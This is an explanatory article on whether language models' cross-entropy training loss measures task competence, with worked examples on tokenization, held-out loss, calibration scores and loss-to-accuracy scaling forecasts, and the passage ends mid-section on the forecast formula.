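# Whether training loss measures a language model's competence, and how well models judge their own abilities

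## What loss, competence and calibration mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers adjust its numerical weights, or parameters, until it gives high probability to text that people wrote. The same network can then translate, write programs, take exams and, with access to tools, carry out long pieces of work. People normally test how well a model does these things by assembling tasks, running the model on them and marking the results. Good tests take time and money, but two other possible measures of ability require almost no extra work. One is the loss, a number produced during training that measures how well the model predicts text. The other is the model's own answer when asked how likely it is to solve a given problem. Whether either can replace testing depends largely on what it measures.

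A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which often has tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of being the next token. To produce text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Training on next-token prediction over a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers add that tendency in post-training, by training the model further on examples of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for solved problems. The result is an assistant, a reasoner or an agent.

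### The loss on one sentence

Cross-entropy loss turns the model's probabilities into a single number. For each token in a text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take its logarithm and change the sign. The loss is the average over the text. For a text of N tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(t_n \mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1})$$

A lower loss is better. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and each halving of the probability adds the same fixed amount, so a token with a one-in-a-million chance adds about twenty times as much as a token at even odds.

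A tokenizer might split the sentence "The cat sat." into four tokens, to which a model might give the invented probabilities below. The loss is in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

| Token | Probability | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 2.77 | 4 |
| cat | 1/128 | 4.85 | 7 |
| sat | 1/8 | 2.08 | 3 |
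| . | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| Whole sentence | 1/65,536 | 11.09 | 16 |

The cross-entropy loss is 11.09 divided by 4, or 2.77 nats per token (4 bits). Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, so it is e^2.77 = 16. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens at each step.

Bits per byte divides the total loss in bits by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters. Plain English takes one byte for each letter, space or full stop, so the sentence has 12 bytes and the model scores 16/12 = 1.33 bits per byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion from a loss L in nats per token:

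$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2} = \frac{4}{12}\times\frac{2.77}{0.693} = 1.33$$

### Training loss and held-out loss

The training loss is this average computed on the training set. The held-out loss, also called the validation loss, is the same average computed on text that developers kept out of training. Only the held-out loss measures how well the model predicts new text, because a model could in principle store its whole training set and predict it perfectly.

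For years, the difference between training loss and loss on fresh text hardly mattered. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) describes most pretraining as a single pass over a large web corpus, and in a single pass the two losses nearly agree. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) explains why. The training software computes the loss on each batch before the model has learned from it, so that loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on fresh text from the same source. The estimate is still noisy, and a smoothed training curve lags a little behind the current model. On a second pass the argument fails, because the text has already shaped the weights. Aitchison also shows that the weights that minimise the loss on a finite dataset put all the probability on whatever token followed in that dataset, even where other tokens could plausibly have followed.

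When a model trains repeatedly on the same data, its training loss can keep falling while its held-out loss rises. Statisticians call this overfitting. The model gets better at predicting the sample it trained on and worse at predicting other text. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained an 85-million-parameter model on fixed samples of 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Training loss kept falling, but held-out loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs (full passes over the data) and then rose. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports that a 336-million-parameter model trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text had a held-out loss of 4.89 nats after about five epochs and 7.61 nats after 32. Its perplexity rose from about 133 to about 2,000, though this result comes from a single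 run.

When models train on repeated data, training loss can rank them in the wrong order. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush, Barak and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on fewer unique tokens, repeated more often, had lower training loss because they overfitted. The paper therefore used held-out loss as its main measure. Min found the same reversal when comparing two training recipes for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At later epochs, batches of 16 sequences gave lower training loss but higher held-out loss than batches of 64.

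The number of safe passes over the training data varies with model size and training details. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the best stopping point fell from 21 epochs to 6 as the models grew from 11 million to 680 million parameters. Min moved it from 20 to 32 epochs for the 1.5-billion-parameter model by changing training details, such as repacking documents into new sequences on each pass. These are small models trained on deliberately small corpora, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that a few repetitions made no significant difference to held-out loss. But repetition is likely to become more common. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, point out that computing power is growing faster than the supply of high-quality text, which pushes developers towards second and third passes.

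Even held-out loss must be measured carefully. Min separated training and validation text by whole documents, so that no article was split between them. Kim, Kotha, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, measured the loss in all their experiments on the same validation set of 4 million tokens.

### When two losses are comparable

Loss per token depends on what counts as a token. A second model might have a tokenizer that treats "sat" and the full stop as one token. If it gives that token a probability of 1/32, the product of the 1/8 and 1/4 in the table, both models assign the cat sentence the same probability, 1 in 65,536. But the second model's loss is 5.33 bits per token instead of 4, and its perplexity is about 40 instead of 16, because the same 16 bits are divided among three tokens instead of four. Both models have a loss of 1.33 bits per byte. *Bridging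 the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (Choe, Al-Rfou, Guo and colleagues, 2019) bases its own conversion between units on the fact that a text holds the same amount of information however it is segmented.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, make the same point with untrained models. Such a model spreads its probability about evenly over its vocabulary of V tokens, so its loss per token is the logarithm of V. That is 10.8 nats for the 50,257-token vocabulary that Yang and colleagues used, and 11.5 for Min's vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. The model with the smaller vocabulary would therefore have the better loss per token, although neither model has learned anything.

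Bits per byte is the usual remedy, but Schaeffer and Koyejo show that it is not fully independent of the tokenizer, although many papers describe it that way. On English web text, untrained models with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens score better in bits per byte than untrained models with larger or smaller ones. The best size is 504 on Hindi text and 117,000 on Russian. This happens because a common kind of tokenizer builds its vocabulary from data and turns frequent strings into single tokens. Even a uniform guess over those tokens favours common text, so the tokenizer contains some information about the language before the network has learned any. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) had earlier concluded that the tokenizer is part of the model and that even measures per word or per character can compare only models that share one. That seems stricter than necessary, because bits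 per byte does compare how well two combinations of tokenizer and network predict the same text, though it is a mistake to credit the whole difference to the network.

Changing the unit doesn't make losses on different texts comparable, because some texts are easier to predict than others. For any model, a licence notice that appears in a million files is easy to predict, while a list of telephone numbers is nearly impossible. Yang and colleagues report a held-out loss of 3.86 nats per token for one of their models on FineWeb, a corpus of web pages. Min reports 3.33 for a model on DCLM-Baseline, a more heavily filtered corpus. The models also differ in vocabulary and amount of training data. The gap of half a nat combines the effects of all these differences, so it is almost no evidence of which model can do more.

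### Competence

Competence is the rate at which a model succeeds on a stated set of tasks under stated conditions. A model that solves 120 of 200 problems has a competence of 60% on that set. The conditions include the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts, and they can matter as much as the model. For example, suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a checker can recognise a correct solution. Allowing ten attempts instead of one raises the success rate from 20% to 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

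A model's score also depends on how its answers are marked. On multiple-choice benchmarks, an evaluator can use at least two methods: list the options in the prompt and compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, or show only the question and compare the probabilities of the answers' full text. When Schaeffer and Koyejo ran 49 small trained models on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, all of them performed at chance on the letters. That score should not be taken as a measure of the models' knowledge of the subjects, because a model can fail by being unable to handle the format. The chance score also needs to be stated. Their untrained models always chose the first option and scored 22.95% on the same benchmark, which is the share of questions whose correct answer is listed first.

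Competence in this sense is always competence at particular tasks, so a model has no single level of it. A benchmark estimates competence from a sample of tasks, and the result applies to other tasks only to the extent that they resemble the sample. Loss similarly depends on the text used to measure it, but loss and competence are different quantities and need not move together. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an example from post-training on long written-out reasoning. As the number of passes over the examples (epochs) grew, training loss approached zero and held-out loss rose substantially, which are the usual signs of overfitting, yet accuracy on the reasoning tasks improved. Part of the gain may have come from the models finishing more of their answers, since an unfinished answer is unlikely to be correct. They finished only 24% of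 their answers after one epoch and about 89% after 32.

### Confidence and calibration

The other easily obtained signal is confidence, the probability a model gives to an answer or attempt being right. Evaluators can read it from the model's output probabilities or ask the model to state it in words. Asking before the attempt gives an in-advance estimate, and asking afterwards gives an after-the-fact estimate. Both are forecasts of success, so evaluators can judge them with the same tools they would use for weather forecasts.

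A forecaster is calibrated if confidence matches frequency: of the cases to which it gives 70%, 70% turn out right. Overconfidence is the average predicted success rate minus the actual one. Discrimination is a separate virtue, the degree to which higher confidence goes to the successes and lower confidence to the failures. Three scores recur in the literature:

- Expected calibration error sorts the forecasts into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the groups' size.
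- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose two forecasters each attempt ten tasks and solve five. Before every attempt, they state their probability of success. Forecaster A gives 50% every time. Forecaster B gives 90% on the five tasks it solves and 80% on the five it fails.

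| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 50% | 85% |
| Actual success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 35 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.45 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Forecaster A is calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide which of the ten tasks to give it. Forecaster B perfectly separates the tasks it solves from those it fails, but it fails all five tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. B is overconfident overall, as language models usually are about their own success. Its expected calibration error is larger than its overconfidence because its forecasts are 10 points too low on the tasks it solves and 80 points too high on the tasks it fails. These errors partly cancel when overconfidence is calculated, but not when calibration error is. The Brier score penalizes miscalibration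 and rewards discrimination. Here B's miscalibration outweighs its better discrimination, so A has the better score.

Cross-entropy loss can score these forecasts as well. If we treat "solved" and "failed" as the two possible next tokens, A's average loss is 0.69 nats and B's is 0.86. Statisticians call this loss a strictly proper score. By Schaeffer and Koyejo's definition, this means that a forecast equal to the true distribution gets a better expected score than any other forecast. The idea that a model with low loss ought to have accurate confidence comes from this property. However, training loss scores the model's forecasts of the next token in a text, not its forecasts of its own success on a task.

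A is more useful for estimating the overall success rate, which is competence in the sense above, because its average confidence is exactly right while B's is 35 points too high. For predicting which tasks will go well, B is the better guide. Calibration, like competence, holds for a particular set of tasks. If A attempted ten easier tasks, solved nine and still answered 50% each time, it would be underconfident by 40 points without having changed how it forecasts.

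## What cross-entropy loss measures

The case for using loss as a measure of competence starts from the fact that people wrote the training text and used their abilities to write it. Someone who writes "17 × 6 = 102" has usually done the multiplication, and a model that can multiply is in a good position to give "102" a high probability. The argument has three premises:

1. Predicting text draws on the abilities that produced it.
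2. A lower loss means better prediction.
3. The improvement in prediction falls on the tokens that need those abilities.

If all three hold, a model with lower loss has more of the abilities people used to write the text and should succeed at more of the tasks that require them.

Premise 1 is plausible for many tokens, but a model can often predict a token without the ability that its writer used. It can copy "102" if the number appears earlier in the document, or recall it if the same sum appears on thousands of web pages. Other tokens can't be reliably predicted with any ability. A person who writes "I rolled a 4" looked at the die, and a model that has only the preceding words can't do better than one chance in six. Much of what people write is like this, because they measured it, looked it up or happened to do it. Some abilities leave only their results in text. A published proof rarely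 includes the failed attempts that came before it, so a model could learn to predict finished proofs fairly well without learning how to search for one.

So premise 1 is true of some tokens and false of others, and the loss gives every token the same weight.

### Entropy plus divergence

Premise 2 has an exact version. Suppose that, in some source of text, the token t follows a given context with probability p(t), and that a model gives it probability q(t). The model's average loss over many continuations of that context is

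$$-\sum_t p(t)\log q(t) \;=\; -\sum_t p(t)\log p(t) \;+\; \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The right-hand side follows from writing log q as log p minus log(p/q). The sum of −p log p is the entropy of the source, which measures how unpredictable the next token is for a predictor that has the true probabilities. The sum of p log(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the source, which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the true ones and positive otherwise. Averaged over contexts, the expected loss on a whole body of text is likewise the entropy of the text plus the divergence of the model from it.

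For example, suppose three tokens can follow a context, with true probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and a model gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The model's average loss is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.75 bits. The entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. The remaining 0.25 bits are divergence, the only part that a perfect model would eliminate.

These quantities can also be read as code lengths. A compression program can use a model's probabilities to give short codes to probable tokens and long codes to improbable ones, storing a text in about as many bits as the model's total loss on it. The sentence "The cat sat." takes 12 bytes, or 96 bits, as ordinary characters. The model in the earlier example had a total loss of 16 bits on this sentence, so a program using that model could store it in about 16 bits, provided that whoever unpacks the file has the same model. Entropy is the shortest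 average code length that any method could achieve for the source, and divergence is the number of extra bits needed when the code uses the model's probabilities instead of the true ones.

Nobody knows the entropy of ordinary text. To calculate it, we would need the true probability of each token after each context, but a context of a few hundred words usually occurs only once, so we can't estimate these probabilities by counting. *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (2026) follows the standard practice of using a good model's loss as an upper bound, since the expected loss of any model is at least as large as the entropy. The gap between this bound and the entropy is the model's divergence, which is also unknown.

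*Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) similarly treats well-trained models as approximations of the best possible predictor for a given context length. One of its three models, RecurrentGemma-9B, had a much higher loss than the other two on very short contexts, so the paper concludes that it is a poor approximation there. Comparing models this way can show that one is worse than its peers, but not how far the best of them is from the lowest possible loss.

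It is hard to say how large an improvement in loss is without knowing the entropy of the text, which is the lowest expected loss any model can have. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.1 nats per token and another has 2.0. If the entropy is 1.9, the second model's divergence (its loss minus the entropy) is half the first's. If the entropy is 1.0, the second model's divergence is only one eleventh smaller.

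The difference between two models' losses is easier to interpret than either loss alone. The entropy is the same for two models tested on the same text, so it cancels, and the difference in their expected losses equals the difference in their divergences. Premise 2 is therefore safe if it means only that the model with the lower loss has probabilities closer to those of the source, as measured by divergence. A reduction of 0.1 nats means that the model gives the actual tokens about 10.5% more probability on (geometric) average. The definition of loss doesn't determine how this changes the number of exam questions the model answers correctly, and the change may be different at 3 nats than at 2. To find out, researchers have to run models on tasks and fit a curve.

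### Closer to the text, but not always more often right

Divergence is also an asymmetric measure of closeness. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) notes that a model's loss is infinite unless it gives some probability to every text in the sample, and that this property is not clearly desirable. A model could write flawless prose and still have an infinite loss because it gave zero probability to one odd human-written sentence in the sample.

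Giving some probability to text that nobody would write raises a model's loss only slightly. Suppose a model's probabilities match the source perfectly, except that it reserves 10% for nonsense at every step. It gives each real token 0.9 times the right probability, which raises its loss by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats per token. Yet a 50-token answer sampled from these probabilities has only a 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, chance of containing no nonsense.

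A related problem is that minimizing cross-entropy can favor a less accurate model when a question has several correct answers. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) constructs a case in which the model with the lowest cross-entropy on correct demonstrations puts a quarter of its probability on wrong answers, even though another available model is never wrong. This happens because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the answer the demonstrator gave, so it doesn't distinguish other correct answers from wrong ones.

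This can affect comparisons between models. Suppose people asked to name a prime number below 10 answer 2 in 70% of cases and 3, 5 and 7 in 10% each. One model gives each of the four primes a probability of 25%, so it is never wrong, and its loss is ln 4, or 1.386 nats per answer. Another gives 60% to 2, 5% to each of the other primes and 25% to numbers that aren't prime, so it is wrong a quarter of the time. Its loss is still lower, at 1.256 nats, because its probabilities are closer to what people say, which is consistent with premise 2.

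Loss is also measured under different conditions from those of a task. When the loss is computed, the model receives the correct preceding text at every step, even if it would have written something else, whereas during a task it continues its own text. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* notes that small errors can then compound, because the model was not trained on its own output. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* compares a model's loss on human text with the entropy of the text it generates. According to the earlier work it summarises, entropy per step rises and quality falls as the generated text grows longer. Loss on human text does not directly measure this drift, which matters most for tasks that need long answers.

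### What an average hides

The loss is an average over tokens, but premise 3 depends on where in the text the improvement falls. In a 1,000-token solution to a problem, 10 tokens might decide whether the answer is right (a sign, a variable, a few digits), while the other 990 are wording. Further training might raise the probability of each decisive token from 0.1 to 0.9 and leave the rest unchanged.

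| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each decisive token | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Contribution of the ten tokens to the mean loss | 0.0230 nats | 0.0011 nats |
| Chance of producing all ten correctly | 1 in 10 billion | 35% |

The mean loss falls by 10 × ln 9 / 1,000, or 0.022 nats. That change is nearly invisible on a loss curve that runs from about 11 nats for an untrained model to 2 or 3 for a trained one. But the model goes from practically never solving a problem in one attempt to solving it about a third of the time.

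The mean loss would also fall by 0.022 nats if the model gave each of the other 990 tokens about 2.2% more probability, say 0.511 instead of 0.5. The model would then predict the wording slightly better, but its chance of getting all ten decisive tokens right would still be 1 in 10 billion. We therefore can't tell from the mean loss which of the two changes took place.

This is possible, but it may not be common. If a model that gets better at wording usually also gets better at signs and digits, the average loss will reflect both. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing the mean loss with the median, which is the loss on the middle token when all tokens are ranked from easiest to hardest. A few tokens with very high loss can change the mean a lot without affecting the median.

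In one experiment, researchers invented 120 facts about fictional entities and wrote 30 questions and answers for each. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 20 of each 30 and tested it on the other 10. Loss and accuracy improved together for the first five passes over the data. Between the fifth and twelfth passes, the mean loss on the test answers rose by 60%, to 0.346 nats, but the share of test questions the model failed rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%. The median loss per token stayed at about 0.0001 nats, while the 95th percentile rose from 1.01 to 1.49.

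The mean loss correctly indicated that the model had become worse, but it greatly overstated the decline. One explanation is that loss can keep rising on questions the model already gets wrong. If the probability of the right answer falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the loss triples, but a model that was already going to fail the question still fails it.

Their other experiment used distillation, in which a student model learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher model. The teacher and students each had about 34 million parameters and wrote simple stories. Some students learned from the teacher's whole distribution and others from only its 5, 15 or 40 most probable tokens. The student restricted to 5 tokens had the highest mean loss, 1.708 nats against 1.489 for the student that learned from the whole distribution, but the lowest median loss. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated 200 continuations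 from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, this student came first, with 2.06 against 1.92. Across 15 checkpoints (copies of the models saved at different stages of training), the rank correlation with rating was −0.19 for mean loss and −0.91 for median loss, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher rating. The models are small, their final ratings differ only slightly, and a story's rating is quite different from a success rate on a task.

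As a control, Guo and colleagues also trained models from scratch in the ordinary way, with different sizes and learning rates. Across those 18 checkpoints, mean loss and rating had a rank correlation of −0.98. When models differ only in size, learning rate and length of training, their losses on easy and hard tokens tend to fall together, so averaging them loses little information. Premise 3 is therefore a reasonable assumption for models that share a training recipe, but a much riskier one when the recipes differ.

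### A theorem about copying

Averaging can also hide a complete failure on a single input. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved this for a simple task: the model reads a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop symbol, and must then write out the same string. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the usual architecture of language models, in which each prediction depends only on earlier tokens. The way it encodes the position of a token meets a mathematical condition called compactness, which most schemes in common use do.
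- The model always writes the more probable bit.
- The probabilities never fall below some tiny fixed value, so a single error can't make the loss infinite.
- There is an endless string of bits such that the model correctly copies its first n bits for every n, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than one half.

Therefore, at every sufficiently large length, the model miscopies at least one other string, yet its mean loss on that string is at most slightly above −log(1 − γ), the highest mean loss it could have on the string it copies correctly. If the model is certain of every bit in the original string, so that γ is zero, its mean loss on the miscopied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

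The proof uses a result by Pasten and colleagues (2025). In a Transformer of this kind, changing a small enough fraction of a long input, but not the last symbol, hardly changes the output. If we flip one bit in a long string that the model copies correctly, the model's probabilities barely change, so it still writes out the original string and gets exactly one bit wrong. The loss on that bit may be large, but it has an upper limit, so its contribution to the average loss approaches zero as the string gets longer.

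Suppose the string has 1,000 bits and the model gives the correct bit a probability of 0.999 everywhere except at the flipped position, where it gives 0.001. The loss is 6.9 nats on the flipped bit and 0.001 nats on each of the other 999. The mean loss is 0.008 nats and the perplexity is 1.008, close to the ideal value of 1, even though the model fails the task every time.

Veličković and colleagues add that the failure is hard to correct by training, because the gradient, which determines how the weights are adjusted, is also an average over the string and shrinks towards zero along with the loss. They also extend the analysis to random sampling. If the string is long enough for the continuity result to apply and the chance of a random slip anywhere in it is small, the model will probably still write the original string when it should write the altered one.

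They tested the predictions on a small Transformer trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and on Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose Google model with 4 billion parameters. The easy string was all zeros, and the hard one was the same except for a 1 at the end. As the strings grew longer, the models' probabilities on the two inputs converged, and so did the losses. The probability of continuing the string of zeros stayed high at most lengths, while the probability of copying the other string correctly collapsed. Gemma's probabilities and losses are noisy because the model sometimes miscounted and gave probability to a line break or to ending its answer early.

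The theorem shows that some strings have low loss but are copied incorrectly. It doesn't show how often similar strings appear in ordinary text, and it doesn't concern the average loss over a large and varied sample of documents. It also doesn't help evaluators choose between two models, because every model that meets the assumptions has such strings. A model with a lower loss on ordinary text might still copy more strings correctly than a model with a higher one. But the theorem does mean that evaluators can't infer from a low mean loss on one long input that the model handled that input correctly. The mean is less informative when the input is longer and fewer of its tokens matter (premise 3). Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by looking at the loss on the tokens that decide the answer.

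### Correctness and confidence

Looking only at the decisive tokens doesn't solve everything, because even the loss on a single token combines two things: whether the model favours the right answer and how strongly. Yes/no questions show this most clearly. Suppose a model answers a share a of the questions correctly and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. Its loss per question is

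$$L = -a\log c-(1-a)\log(1-c)$$

Model X is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident. Model Y is right 90% of the time and always 99.5% confident. X has a loss of 0.500 nats and Y has a loss of 0.534, so picking the model with the lower loss would mean picking X, which makes twice as many mistakes. Y's loss is higher because each of its mistakes has a loss of 5.3 nats, compared with 1.6 for each of X's.

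The derivation of entropy and divergence applies here too, with accuracy as the true probability and confidence as the model's:

$$L = \underbrace{-a\log a-(1-a)\log(1-a)}_{\text{left after recalibration}} \;+\; \underbrace{a\log\frac{a}{c}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-c}}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss | Left after recalibration | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% | 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
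| Model Y | 90% | 99.5% | 0.534 | 0.325 | 0.209 |

Recalibrating Y means replacing its 99.5% confidence with 90% and leaving its answers unchanged. Its loss falls to 0.325, well below X's, which reverses the ranking. Y was already better at answering the questions, but miscalibration had added 0.209 nats to its loss.

Underconfidence can do the same. A model that is right 90% of the time but only 60% confident has a loss of 0.551, which is higher than X's and even Y's.

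Recalibration still requires testing, though. Someone has to mark Y's answers to learn that its 99.5% should have been 90%, and marking them already gives its accuracy.

The loss that remains after recalibration depends on more than accuracy. For example, one model might be certain about half of the questions and right about all of them, and 60% confident about the other half and right about 60% of those. It is perfectly calibrated, with an accuracy of 80% and a loss of 0.337. Another calibrated model that is 85% confident on every question and right 85% of the time has a loss of 0.423. The less accurate model has the lower loss because its confidence distinguishes questions it will get right from questions it may get wrong. This ability is useful, but accuracy doesn't measure it.

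These examples show that "better prediction" in premise 2 is ambiguous. If it means better probabilities, the premise follows from the mathematics. But the argument only works if it means more correct answers, and in that sense the premise is not true in general. This mismatch was found before today's models existed. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* describes a comparison between a grammar learned from raw sentences and one learned from sentences that people had already analysed. The first was far worse at grouping words into phrases, even though its cross-entropy was slightly better, a difference that was probably not significant.

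Veličković and colleagues used the same formula for yes/no questions to calculate how much more accurate a model must become to justify a given rise in confidence. They plotted the results as equal-perplexity curves, which join combinations of accuracy and confidence that have the same loss. By their formula, Model X would need about 90.6% accuracy at 99.5% confidence to keep its loss at 0.500. Model Y's accuracy is slightly lower, at 90%.

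The curves show that when a model that guesses at random becomes more confident, its accuracy must often rise by more than 5 to 10 percentage points before its loss improves. As its confidence approaches 100%, the accuracy it needs also approaches 100%. A model that starts out accurate but only 60% confident can lower its loss by becoming more confident, even if its accuracy drops considerably. These results assume that a model is equally confident in every prediction, but real models' confidence varies.

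To see how often the problem arises in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer on parity, the task of saying whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The rule is simple, but Transformers are known to have trouble applying it to strings longer than those they trained on. The training strings had up to 16 bits. The researchers trained the model for 5,000 steps, saved a copy every 100 steps, and tested each copy on new strings of those lengths and on strings of 128 bits.

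On the familiar lengths, loss and accuracy agreed well, with a correlation of −0.94. On the long strings, the correlation was positive, so copies with a higher loss tended to be more accurate. The most accurate copy there had one of the worst losses and was among the most confident in the whole experiment. This is one small model on one artificial task, and the result on familiar lengths supports premise 2 as much as the result on long strings undermines it. But the long-string result fits the arithmetic of cross-entropy, because confidence that was justified on familiar inputs adds heavily to the loss when the model makes mistakes on unfamiliar ones. A few confident mistakes are enough to outweigh a gain in accuracy. Held-out loss on text like the training data doesn't show this effect.

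### Which part of the loss falls as models grow

If loss mixes correctness with confidence, its steady fall as models grow could come from either. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, tried to separate them by looking at ranks. For each token in a text, they counted how many other tokens the model had rated as more probable than the correct one. The count is 0 if the correct token was the model's first choice, 1 if it was the second, and so on. They then grouped the tokens by this count, which they call the rank-based error, and found that the loss is exactly

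$$L = H + D - \log C$$

The share of tokens with rank-based error e is p_e. For each value of e, the model's probabilities for the correct tokens have a geometric mean. C is the sum of these means over all values of e, and q_e is each mean's share of that sum. The error-entropy H is the sum of −p_e log p_e over all values of e, the self-alignment D is the sum of p_e log(p_e/q_e), and the confidence term is log C.

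Error-entropy depends only on how the model ranks the tokens. It is low when the correct token nearly always has the same rank, which in a trained model means near the top. Self-alignment measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies of its own errors. The confidence term is larger when the model gives the correct tokens more probability at each rank. It is subtracted, so raising it lowers the loss.

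On yes/no questions, the correct answer is Model Y's first choice 90% of the time and its second choice 10% of the time. The typical probabilities for these choices are 0.995 and 0.005, which add up to 1, so the confidence term is zero. Error-entropy is 0.325 and self-alignment is 0.209, matching the earlier figures for the loss that remains after recalibration and the loss from miscalibration. With a vocabulary of thousands of tokens and varying confidence, the formula no longer reduces to these two parts, but its purpose is similar.

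Yan and colleagues computed the three terms for 32 models with 14 million to about 70 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, web pages from the C4 corpus, and code from GitHub. They then tested how well each term fitted a power law in model size, in which multiplying the size by a fixed factor always multiplies the term by another fixed factor. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the fit explains, for all the models together.

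| Text | Whole loss | Error-entropy | Self-alignment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| C4 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| GitHub | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

They conclude that only error-entropy follows a power law, and that the loss as a whole seems to follow one because error-entropy makes up most of it. This supports premise 2, since it suggests that bigger models have a lower loss mainly because they rank the correct token higher, not just because they are more confident. Their observations of models during training also support this, since error-entropy is the largest term at the start and falls first, while the other two improve later.

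The claim that only error-entropy follows a power law is too strong. Within the Qwen2.5 family of models, self-alignment also fits one well on all three kinds of text, with R² between 0.85 and 0.95. Within the GPT-2 family, the confidence term has an R² of 0.94 on C4. In the table, error-entropy's R² is only 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the whole loss's, and within the Pythia and GPT-2 families, the whole loss fits slightly better on C4. The clearest case for error-entropy is GPT-2 on GitHub code, where its R² is 0.93, compared with 0.07 for the whole loss.

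Yan and colleagues also use their split to explain why loss in very large models falls more slowly than a power law predicts. Error-entropy accounts for nearly 90% of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones, so the terms that don't shrink with size have more influence. That may be part of the explanation, but the entropy of text would also cause a slowdown, because it is a part of the loss that can never disappear, and the total must level off as the rest shrinks. Error-entropy itself can't follow a power law towards zero forever. Even a perfect predictor would often rank the wrong number first after "I rolled a", so the correct number's rank would vary and error-entropy would stay above zero.

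Error-entropy measures how consistent the correct token's ranks are, not how high, so it isn't quite a measure of accuracy either. Although real models don't behave this way, a model that always ranked the correct token fifth would have an error-entropy of zero and would never be right with its first choice. Error-entropy also weighs every token equally, so ten decisive tokens in a thousand have as little influence on it as on the mean loss, and it does nothing to establish premise 3. Yan and colleagues argue that error-entropy is the part of the loss that best reflects a model's performance, but their measurements relate it to model size, which doesn't establish that it is related to success on tasks.

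## How well loss predicts accuracy on tasks

Developers want to know how a large model will score on benchmarks before they pay to train it. Loss usually falls smoothly as training runs grow, so developers can make a fair estimate of a large model's loss from a few small ones. If accuracy also depends on loss in a regular way, they can convert the predicted loss into a predicted score.

### The two-step forecast

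The forecast starts with several small models that differ in how much computation, or compute, went into training them. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that training performs. They fit a curve from compute C to held-out loss L, usually a power law plus a constant:

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

A and α come from the fit, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Researchers then test the same small models on a benchmark and fit another curve, from loss to accuracy. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give the widely used logistic version. With k positive, it is

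$$\text{accuracy} = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{\,k(L-L_0)}}$$

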